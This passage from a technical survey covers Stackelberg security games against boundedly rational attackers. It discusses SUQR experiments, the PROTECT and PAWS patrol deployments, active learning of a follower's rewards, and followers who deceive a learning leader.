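Nguyen and colleagues developed SUQR in response. Their experiments involved 547 people and 11,102 games. In a separate set of 100 payoff tables, players' choices were consistent with SUQR in 51% of cases and with the ordinary logit model in 8%, according to a statistical test. The next table shows how often patrols based on SUQR did significantly better or worse than MATCH, out of 22 payoff tables in each setting.

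| Setting | SUQR better | No significant difference | MATCH better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers, 8 targets | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| The same, with MATCH given subjective utility and a tuned β | 5 | 14 | 3 |
| Intelligence experts, 8 targets | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 targets, old weights | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 targets, refitted weights | 11 | 10 | 1 |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that modelling human decisions is worthwhile. The second row suggests that much of the benefit comes from knowing what attackers pay attention to, since MATCH performed nearly as well when it used the same information.

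The experts were 27 current or former members of an Israeli intelligence unit. Their fitted λ in the ordinary logit model was 0.91, compared with 0.77 for the online workers, so they were somewhat more sensitive to payoffs. SUQR patrols still earned more against them than DOBSS patrols in all 22 payoff tables, and the difference was significant in 19. Experts are a better stand-in for real attackers than students or online workers, but they were still playing a game for points.

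### Why the weights are not rewards

The researchers set the rewards in these experiments, so we know the true values. A player who wanted to earn as much as possible would maximise expected value. SUQR instead describes how people use the numbers on the screen, and it predicts their choices better. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that players follow simple rules of thumb. Extra flexibility alone doesn't explain SUQR's success, since a version with five weights fitted only 44% of the test cases.

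Taken literally, the weights imply strange preferences. Raising the reward at a target from 1 to 10 multiplies the odds of an attack by 28, even if a guard is always there, so the attacker can never collect the reward. Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 cuts the odds by about three-quarters, even at a target that nobody ever guards.

The weights also changed with the task. For online workers, the weight on penalties was 0.41 times the weight on rewards with eight targets and 0.64 times with 24 targets. A change in λ would have multiplied both weights by the same factor, leaving this ratio unchanged. The players' payment scheme was the same, so the weights probably reflect how people cope with more information.

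A defender moving patrols between similar targets can use SUQR's weights without interpreting them, because it only needs to predict attackers' choices well. But a government using the weights to decide whether to raise fines has to interpret them. SUQR predicts that a higher fine deters poachers as much in unpatrolled areas as in patrolled ones, and the experiments give little reason to trust that prediction.

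### Why three patrols can be enough

Outside the laboratory, the defender doesn't know the attacker's rewards and penalties. Haghtalab, Fang and colleagues (2016), in *Three Strategies to Success*, assume only that the attacker gives a logit response to a linear function *w*ₜ*x*ₜ + *c*ₜ for each target. The constant *c*ₜ is the target's appeal when unguarded, and *w*ₜ is the effect of coverage. Both expected value and SUQR have this form. For target *t* and a reference target *n*, the attack probabilities satisfy

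$$\log\frac{q_t}{q_n}=w_tx_t+c_t-w_nx_n-c_n$$

Adding the same number to every constant changes nothing, so we can set *c*ₙ = 0. With *n* targets, there are then 2*n* − 1 unknowns. Each patrol policy provides *n* − 1 equations. Two policies therefore give one equation too few, but three can be enough for any number of targets. With three guards and eight doors, the general method for leaders in the previous section would need 56 policies, one for each way of placing the guards.

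For a logit attacker with λ = 0.55 in the two-area park, the calculation is simple.

1. With no patrols, the attacker goes north 94% of the time. The log-odds are 2.75, which is the extra appeal of the north.
2. With the team in the north on half the days and at home otherwise, the attacker goes north 50% of the time. The log-odds have fallen by 2.75, so *w* for the north is −5.5.
3. With the team in the south on half the days instead, the attacker goes north 98.4% of the time. The log-odds have risen to 4.125, so *w* for the south is −2.75.

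If we plot each policy's coverage of target *t* against its coverage of target *n*, the three points must not lie on a straight line. In the park, they always lie on one if the team goes out every day, because the two coverages then add up to 1. From such policies, the defender could still learn how to divide one team's time, but not what a second team would achieve.

To learn each linear function to within ε, Haghtalab and colleagues need a number of attacks under each policy of order

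$$\frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon\,\nu\,\kappa}\right)^2\log\frac{n}{\delta}$$

where ρ is the smallest attack probability, ν the smallest difference in any target's coverage between two policies, κ a measure of how far the points are from a line, and δ the permitted chance of failure. The theorem requires coverage to differ at every target, which is stricter than necessary, as the example shows. If the defender's payoffs lie between −1 and 1 and ε is at most ¼, the policy that looks best under the estimated model is within 8ε of the true best.

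In simulations with 8 to 16 targets, the error in the predicted attack probabilities was two percentage points or less when the model had more than 2,000 attacks per policy to learn from. Haghtalab and colleagues consider this amount of data realistic because rangers in some areas find over a thousand snares a year. At that rate, collecting enough data for three policies would take about six years, and perhaps longer, since one poacher may set many snares together. On data from human players, fitting the model to the three most different policies gave better predictions than fitting it to the three most similar ones in 26 of 30 payoff tables, although the predictions were scored partly on the policies used for fitting.

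The fitted values of *c*ₜ and *w*ₜ still don't determine the attacker's rewards. If attackers maximise expected value with logit noise, *c*ₜ is λ times the reward and −*w*ₜ is λ times the gap between reward and penalty. Under SUQR, *c*ₜ combines reward and penalty, and *w*ₜ measures only how sensitive attackers are to patrols. The recommended patrols are the same under both interpretations, but the inferred rewards differ.

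### Quantal Stackelberg equilibrium

A defender's best policy against a noisy attacker, together with the attacker's response, is called a quantal Stackelberg equilibrium. Unlike the players in a QRE, the defender makes no mistakes and takes into account how its commitment will change the attacker's response. Černý, Lisý and colleagues (2021) point out in *Computing Quantal Stackelberg Equilibrium in Extensive-Form Games* that finding this equilibrium requires the global maximum of the defender's payoff function, whereas a QRE requires policies that are consistent with each other.

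Their example shows why this can be hard. A follower can stop the game, which gives the leader 18 and the follower 14, or continue. If it continues, the leader chooses between actions *y* and *x*. Action *y* gives the leader 12 and the follower 16. Action *x* lets the follower choose again, and the follower will almost always take 11 and leave the leader with −8.

| Leader's commitment | Leader's payoff, λ = 0.33 | Leader's payoff, λ = 0.83 |
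|---|---|---|
| Always *x* | 11.0 | 16.0 |
| *y* 60% of the time | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| Always *y* | 14.0 | 13.0 |

Committing to *x* threatens the follower and makes it more likely to stop. This works well against a careful follower, but a careless one continues too often, so the leader does better by limiting the damage with *y*. In both cases, the payoff function has a peak at each end and a dip between them, so an algorithm that only makes small improvements can get stuck at the lower peak. A leader who assumed a perfectly rational follower would expect a payoff of 18 from any policy with *y* below 60%, including some close to the bottom of the dip.

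Černý and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard in sequential games where players may not see everything that has happened. It is difficult partly because the leader's payoff is a ratio *f*/*g*, since the logit formula divides by a sum. They search for the number *p* at which the maximum of *f* − *pg* is zero, because that *p* is the best achievable ratio. Maximizing *f* − *pg* for each *p* is still hard, so they approximate the curves with straight segments. In 3.5 hours, their algorithm found solutions that a general-purpose solver could not reach in three days.

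Anchoring can also be extended to sequential games. Karwowski, Mańdziuk and Żychowski (2023) tested this in *Sequential Stackelberg Games with bounded rationality*, with university students playing online as followers. Policies that allowed for anchoring earned the leader more than policies designed for a perfectly rational follower.

### Patrol boats and park rangers

The US Coast Guard schedules port patrols with a system called PROTECT, described in *PROTECT in the Ports of Boston, New York and Beyond* (Shieh, An and colleagues, 2012). The system assumes a logit attacker and was, to its designers' knowledge, the first real-world deployment of the quantal response model. According to The Maritime Executive's *USC Engineered AntiTerrorism System Deployed at Ports of Los Angeles*, Boston began using PROTECT in April 2011 and New York in early 2012, and the Coast Guard then extended it to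 Los Angeles and Long Beach.

*A Deployed Quantal Response-Based Patrol Planning System for the U.S. Coast Guard* (2013) reports that the Coast Guard judged the Boston deployment a success. But terrorist attacks on ports are so rare that nobody can fit λ to them or count how many the patrols prevented. The evaluation instead compared the new schedules with schedules drawn up by people, and included an assessment by a team of mock attackers. This is evidence that the patrols were practical and harder to predict, but not that the logit model describes how terrorists behave.

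Poaching leaves far more data. The Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security (PAWS) began as a security game between rangers and poachers. *Deploying PAWS* (Fang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2016) describes its deployment in Malaysia with the conservation organisations Panthera and Rimba. PAWS later became mainly a machine-learning system. It uses patrol records from SMART, a monitoring program for rangers, to predict where poachers will go next, and then plans patrol routes. Mongabay's *Where to patrol next* (2020) describes a ranger in Cambodia finding a leopard snare by a remote forest road where PAWS had directed the patrol.

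*Stay Ahead of Poachers* reports field tests of the newer system in Uganda and Cambodia. Rangers who didn't know the predictions visited areas with different predicted levels of risk, and found more poaching where the predicted risk was high. This is good evidence that PAWS can locate snares. The tests don't show how much poaching the patrols prevented. Measuring that would require comparing similar areas with and without the new patrols.

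### Predicting attacks and predicting responses

Researchers turned to machine learning after behavioural models performed poorly. In *Cloudy with a Chance of Poaching* (2017), Debarun Kar and colleagues compared 41 models on records from Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda. An ensemble of decision trees, which sort areas by a series of yes-or-no questions, predicted attacks better than models based on quantal response. In a month-long field test, rangers using its predictions found a poached elephant and more than a dozen snares.

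The SUQR formula did well in a game where players could see the coverage, reward and penalty of every target. Real poachers aren't shown these values, and their choices may depend on terrain and access in ways that a few weights can't capture, which is a serious objection to using SUQR on them. Patrol records are also hard to learn from. *Stay Ahead of Poachers* reports up to 200 negative examples for every positive one, and bias in the data because rangers only find snares where they look.

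Predicting attacks under past patrols is easier than predicting how poachers will respond to new ones. Haghtalab and colleagues make this point about an earlier method whose accuracy is guaranteed only for patrols like those in the data. If all the past patrols were poor, the method may predict their results accurately and still miss the best patrol.

Imperfect detection makes poachers' response to patrols harder to measure. Suppose that doubling the patrols in an area cuts the number of snares from 10 to 6 and raises the share that rangers find from 50% to 90%. Rangers would then find an average of 5 snares before the change and 5.4 after it. In a predictor trained on these finds, patrols would appear to have almost no effect on poaching, even though doubling them reduced it by 40%.

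A behavioural model can in principle predict how attackers will respond to a new patrol, but only if its assumptions hold. Haghtalab and colleagues assume that the way attackers respond to the current policy doesn't change over time. But *Learning bounded rationality models of the adversary in repeated Stackelberg Security Games* found that people change their choices after successes and failures, and that more data from the first rounds doesn't by itself make a model reliable. Haghtalab and colleagues also concede that park records contain only the patrols that took place, not the probabilities with which they were chosen. An analyst therefore has to decide which patrols belong to the same policy, for example by grouping those from one winter.

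Wang, Perrault and colleagues, in *Scalable Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Models*, suggest training the attacker model on the quality of the defence it produces, rather than building a complete model first and planning afterwards. This should make the model most accurate where errors would change the patrols. It can't make up for missing data, though. If an area has always had the same coverage, its records alone can't show how poachers would respond to a change, so a park that wants to find out has to vary its patrols deliberately.

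## Choosing policies that reveal the rewards a planner needs

A park that varies its patrols to learn how poachers respond can't try every possible patrol. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi work out which policies a leader should try, and how much it has to learn about a follower's rewards before it can use them to plan.

### When a reward estimate is good enough

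An error in a follower's estimated payoffs does no harm if the leader would choose the same policy anyway. Bergerault and colleagues therefore judge an estimate by the policy it leads to. The leader computes the policy μ̂ that would be best if the estimate were correct. The Stackelberg sub-optimality of μ̂ is what the leader loses by using it:

$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(\hat\mu)=\max_{\mu}J(\mu,\nu_{\mu})-J(\hat\mu,\nu_{\hat\mu})$$

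*J* is the leader's true expected reward, and ν_μ is the follower's true response to μ. A reward function is strategically identifiable if enough data can make this loss as small as the leader likes, even if some payoffs remain unknown.

Regret would be a misleading measure here because it holds the follower's policy fixed. In the earlier game where the leader plays up or down, up gives the leader 1 more than down whatever the follower does, so always playing up has no regret. But at λ = 8 the follower nearly always responds to it with left, so the leader earns only 2.00. The best commitment earns 3.22, so always playing up has a sub-optimality of 1.22. The best commitment has zero sub-optimality but a regret of 0.71, which is what the leader would gain by switching to up if the follower didn't react.

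### Why one policy can fail forever

Suppose a leader plays each of its two actions half the time. The follower prefers its first option by 1 against the leader's first action, and its second option by 1 against the leader's second action. On average the two options are equally good, so the follower takes each half the time. An indifferent follower and one with the opposite preferences would do the same, so more data of this kind would never distinguish the three. If the leader played only its first action, they would be easy to tell apart, because at λ = 2 they would choose the first option 88%, 50% and 12% of the time.

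The difference matters if, for example, the leader earns 1 when the follower takes its first option and nothing otherwise. Against the original follower, the leader should always play its first action, which earns 0.88 on average. Against the follower with opposite tastes, that policy earns 0.12. Whatever mix the leader chooses, the amounts by which it falls short of the best possible payoff against each follower add up to 0.76, so it must fall short by at least 0.38 against one of them.

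Bergerault and colleagues turn an example like this into an impossibility lemma. For every λ there is a game in which, whichever single policy the leader observes, two possible reward functions for the follower produce identical data and call for opposite commitments. No algorithm can guarantee, with probability above one half, a loss below

$$\frac13\left(\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda}}-\frac12\right)$$

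This is 0.13 at λ = 2, in a game where the leader's reward is 0 or 1. *Actions Speak What You Want* (Chen, Wang and Yang, 2023) had already pointed out that data from one leader policy may not predict the responses to other policies, even if the data cover every state and action. The lemma adds a measure of how much reward the leader loses as a result.

If the follower has *n* options and its rewards depend on *d* known features, a single policy is enough to determine all the feature weights when the rank condition of Liao and colleagues holds.

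### How fast any leader can learn

Varying the policy makes learning possible, but the leader still needs time to learn. Bergerault and colleagues construct a game in which the leader has *d* actions and wants the follower to take the second of two options. The follower slightly prefers that option against one of the leader's actions, which the leader has to find, and is indifferent against all the others. If the leader divides *K* rounds evenly among its actions, it sees *K*/*d* responses to each. The follower's preference is so slight that it shifts the frequency of the second option by only about a quarter of the standard error in a sample of that size.

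They prove that, for at least one choice of the special action, the expected loss of any algorithm is at least

$$\frac{R_{\max}}{44}\sqrt{\frac dK}$$

provided *d* is at least 32 and *K* at least 4*d*. *R*max is the size of the leader's largest reward. Halving this loss takes four times as many rounds.

The follower's preference in this construction becomes weaker as *K* grows, so the bound describes the worst game for each *K*. In any one game the loss can fall faster, because near a smooth maximum a small error in the policy adds very little loss.

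### Choosing the next policy

The algorithm assumes that the follower gives logit responses with a known λ and that its reward is a weighted sum of known features φ, with unknown weights θ. If the leader plays μ, the average features of the follower's option *b* are ψ(*b*) = Σ μ(*a*)φ(*a*, *b*), where the sum runs over the leader's actions. The Fisher information from one response is then

$$\mathcal I_\mu(\theta)=\lambda^2\,\mathrm{Cov}_b\big[\psi_\mu(b)\big]$$

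The covariance of the options' features weights each option by how often the follower takes it. The leader therefore learns most from policies under which the follower often takes several options with different features. It learns nothing from a policy under which all the options have the same features.

1. In a warm-up phase, the leader has no responses to learn from, so it plans as if the follower chose at random. It decides how many rounds to spend on each of its unmixed actions, so that the action it will know least about is covered as well as possible.
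2. From all the responses so far, the leader finds the weights θ̂ that make them most likely.
3. It adds up the Fisher information from all past rounds, calculated at θ̂, in a matrix *G*. It then plays the policy μ with the highest value of trace(*G*⁻¹ℐ), where ℐ is the information it expects from μ.
4. It observes the follower's response and returns to step 2. After *K* rounds, it computes the best commitment for its final estimate.

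In step 3, *G*⁻¹ gives more weight to the directions the leader knows little about. Suppose the leader faces the original follower from the example above and has seen 90 responses to its first action and 10 to its second. If its estimates are correct, the score is 0.011 for the first action and 0.100 for the second. A mix that plays the second action about 83% of the time has the highest score, 0.110. Mixing in some of the first action makes the follower's decision harder and its response more informative. Wu and colleagues also mix the leader's actions for this reason, but draw the mixes at random.

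*G* includes every past round, so the leader doesn't keep repeating one mix. It could do so if it maximised the information from each round separately. Bergerault and colleagues also bound the loss after a finite number of rounds, whereas Chen, Lei and colleagues have results for their active method that hold only in the limit.

The rule does not depend on the leader's own rewards, so in a park, the most informative patrol might leave the most valuable animals unguarded. The rule also uses some rounds to test policies that the leader would never adopt. But a leader with different aims can later use the same estimate.

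### The guarantee and its cost

The loss depends on how well the leader can predict the responses to two policies, the one it chooses and the best one. If it predicts both well, it can't choose a policy much worse than the best. In every round the leader tried the policy it was most uncertain about, so it was never more uncertain about either of these two than about the one it tried. Its total uncertainty about the policies it tried grows only like *d* log *K* over *K* rounds, so the average per round shrinks roughly like *d*/*K*.

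With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is therefore at most of order

$$R_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{d\,\big(d\lambda S+d+\log(1/\delta)\big)}{K}}$$

up to logarithmic factors, where *S* is an upper limit on the length of θ. The loss shrinks like 1/√*K*, which matches the lower bound. The match in *d* is less clear, because this bound grows like *d* and the lower one like √*d*. Bergerault and colleagues state that the expected loss is of order √(*d*/*K*), but the standard step from a high-probability bound to an average keeps the extra factor of √*d*. With 32 weights, that factor is 5.7.

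*K* also excludes the warm-up, which requires a number of rounds of order

$$\lambda S\,e^{2\lambda S}\,n\,d^2\log(1/\delta)$$

The warm-up has to bring the estimate close enough to the truth for the leader to calculate the Fisher information to within a constant factor. The exponential factor appears because a follower with strong preferences may take an option as rarely as once in *n* exp(2λ*S*) rounds. Raising λ*S* from 2.6 to 8 multiplies the exponential by about 49,000. Learning from a careful follower is still difficult with this method, but the exponential factor affects only the warm-up.

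### Simulated patrols in a park in Cameroon

Real security games make poor tests because the values of the targets are rarely public. Random games aren't a good substitute because a leader can do well in them without randomising. *GUARD* (Krever, Černý and colleagues, 2025) proves that if every payoff is an independent random number between 0 and 1, a leader with *m* actions who doesn't randomise can expect a payoff of 1 − 1/(*m* + 1) against a perfect follower. With ten actions, the usual number in the experiments of Wu and colleagues, that is 0.91 out of a possible 1. *GUARD* instead builds games from public data, including GPS records of six elephants in Lobéké National Park, Cameroon, from 2002 to 2007.

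Bergerault and colleagues tested their algorithm on this game. The park is a five-by-five grid with 23 accessible cells. The rangers choose among 23 ten-step patrol schedules, and a poacher chooses a cell. The features are the cell's value *v*, the fraction *c* of the cell that the patrol covers, and the product *cv*. The poacher's true reward is proportional to *v*(1 − 2*c*/3), so full coverage makes a cell worth two-thirds less. While learning, the rangers want the opposite of what the poacher wants. λ is about 2.2.

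The methods they compared differ mainly in which ranger policies the poacher responds to.

| Method | Ranger policies during learning |
|---|---|
| Active | The most informative policy in each round |
| Online random | A new random policy in each round |
| Fixed random | One random policy throughout |
| Fixed-expert maximum likelihood | The rangers' true best commitment throughout |
| Follower-only least squares | The rangers' QRE policy throughout |
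| Zero-sum least squares | The same, but the observer also learns from the rangers' actions |

The last three methods have an unrealistic advantage, because they learn from rangers who have already solved the game. Even so, averaged over 50 random seeds, the active method roughly matched or beat all the others. Fixed-expert maximum likelihood came close on the original task, but the active method had a clearer lead when the rangers' aims changed after learning. Bergerault and colleagues tested this on ten new sets of priorities for the cells, chosen from 500 random sets to be as different as possible, and gave the methods no new observations.

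A single patrol policy in this game gives 22 equations for three weights, which is usually enough to determine them, so the game doesn't illustrate the impossibility lemma. The experiment shows only that choosing policies well makes learning faster. Random mixes of the 23 schedules probably do worse because they resemble each other, as did the random mixes that Wu and colleagues tried.

A second simulation shows the advantage of active learning more clearly. Only one of the leader's *m* actions affects the follower, and the leader has to discover that this action is worth using. The active method learned this quickly, while the random methods did worse as *m* grew. With 20 actions, one round of playing the informative action gives roughly 90 times as much information as one round of a typical random mix, if the mixes are drawn uniformly. However, neither experiment included PURE, which would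 play the informative action in one round out of 20 and is a stronger baseline than random mixing.

The long warm-up was unnecessary in the park. With the constants from the proof, the guarantee would require more than 15 million warm-up rounds at 95% confidence. Bergerault and colleagues used either 50 or none, and the choice made little difference.

The elephant data are real, but the poachers are simulated and follow the logit model exactly, with the features and the λ that the algorithm assumes. The results therefore can't show how well the method would work for the deployed patrols described earlier.

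### What the leader has to know in advance

As in earlier cases, a leader who assumes the wrong λ can still choose the right policy if the limit *S* is loose enough and the leader doesn't add a fine or payment of known size.

The features are a stronger assumption. Any reward function is linear if every combination of actions has its own feature, but the park game would then have 529 weights instead of three. According to the upper bound, reaching the same loss could take about 31,000 times as many rounds. With only three weights, the warm-up needs at most seven different policies, but the leader then relies on the features to predict the responses to every patrol it hasn't tried. If poachers respond to something the features omit, such as how visible the rangers are on a route, the leader may never try the patrol that would reveal the mistake.

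The follower also has to know each new policy before responding, and poachers need time to notice that the rangers have changed their routine. A park would probably have to keep each policy for weeks, so it could try only a few.

### Games with several steps

Bergerault and colleagues study a repeated game with a single state and list games with changing states as an open problem. Chen, Wang and Yang had already addressed part of this problem. In their model, the leader announces its policy for a whole episode of *H* steps, and the follower gives a logit response. The leader sees the states, both players' actions and its own rewards, but not the follower's rewards.

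Their algorithm keeps a confidence set of follower rewards that fit the responses well. The leader then chooses the policy that would earn it the most if the most favourable member of this set were true. If the policy does well, the leader has lost nothing. If it does badly, the leader has learned that those rewards were wrong. This rule explores only where there is something to gain, unlike the rule of Bergerault and colleagues, so it also limits the leader's losses during learning. For a short-sighted follower and linear features, the total loss over *T* episodes is at most of order

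$$H^2d^{3/2}\sqrt T+(1+\lambda B)H^2d\sqrt T+e^{4\lambda B}(1+\lambda B)^3H^2d^2\log T$$

up to logarithmic factors, where *B* is a bound on the follower's values. The first term comes from the leader's uncertainty about its own future rewards, and the other two from its uncertainty about the follower's responses. The average loss per episode shrinks like 1/√*T*. The exponential multiplies only log *T*, so it matters mostly in the early episodes. A version that is easier to compute uses the single most likely estimate plus a bonus for uncertainty, but then the exponential multiplies √*T* as well.

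If the leader has only old records, Chen, Wang and Yang recommend that it instead choose the policy that does best under the least favourable plausible rewards, since it can't correct an optimistic guess later. The records still need to include a variety of leader policies.

Assuming that followers are short-sighted makes the inference much simpler, but it can produce the wrong rewards when they look ahead. Suppose a poacher can catch 1 in the east today or 2 in the west, but only the east leads to an area where the catch will be 3 tomorrow. A poacher who looks ahead values the east at 4 and the west at 2. An observer who assumes this poacher is short-sighted will conclude that today's catch is better in the east by 2, when it is worse by 1. To avoid this error, the observer has to learn both what each action yields today and where it leads, and separate these two motives for choosing it.

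A uniform shift in rewards also becomes a problem. Adding 1 to every payoff in one area doesn't change what a short-sighted poacher does there, but it gives a farsighted one a reason to travel to that area. To identify the rewards, Chen, Wang and Yang assume that a known weighted sum of the follower's rewards over its own actions always equals a known constant. They concede that this restricts the games their method can handle. With farsighted followers, the average loss still shrinks like 1/√*T*, but the exponential term can grow with the number of steps as well as with λ. They claim computational efficiency only for short-sighted followers with linear features.

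Deciding between a few hypotheses about the follower's behaviour is an easier problem. In *Active Inverse Learning in Stackelberg Trajectory Games*, Yu, Levy and colleagues (2023) let a leader choose its path so that the follower's paths under each hypothesis are as far apart as possible. This works in continuous, dynamic settings, but only if one of the hypotheses is correct.

### Followers who misreport through their actions

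Even the farsighted follower of Chen, Wang and Yang responds honestly to each announced policy, because it plans ahead only within an episode and doesn't consider how its choices will affect the leader's next announcement. A follower who does consider this may mislead the leader, as the one who always played left did in an earlier example. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) studies followers who consistently imitate another type of follower, so that the leader learns the wrong payoffs.

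In the two-area park from the previous section, a perfectly rational poacher goes north unless the rangers spend more than two-thirds of their days there. If the rangers know this, the poacher can expect to get 1.33 per day. But the poacher could pretend to care only about damaging the park, and so go south whenever the rangers spend more than 29% of their days in the north. Believing this, the rangers spend exactly 29% of their days in the north, which makes the expected damage the same in both areas. The poacher can then go north without revealing the pretence, and gets 5.14 per day. The rangers lose 1.86 per day instead of 0.33.

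This deception lowers the poacher's reward while the rangers are learning. If the rangers try an even split, for example, going south brings the poacher 0.5 instead of 3. A patient poacher would accept this loss, since the later gain is 3.81 per day.

*Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (2020) proves that a follower can always compute in polynomial time which fake payoffs would benefit it most. A leader that ignores the follower's rewards and learns only which of its own actions yield the most reward can still be manipulated. *Decentralized Online Learning in General-Sum Stackelberg Games* (2024) shows how a follower who knows the leader's rewards can steer such a leader to an outcome the follower prefers.

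Choosing more informative policies doesn't protect the leader from a follower who imitates another type. If the follower responds to every policy as that type would, including the right amount of noise, the leader's estimate converges to the false rewards and the model fits perfectly. Poachers who work independently have less reason to pretend than a single follower, because a poacher who gives up a good catch to mislead the rangers bears the whole loss but shares the benefit with all the others.
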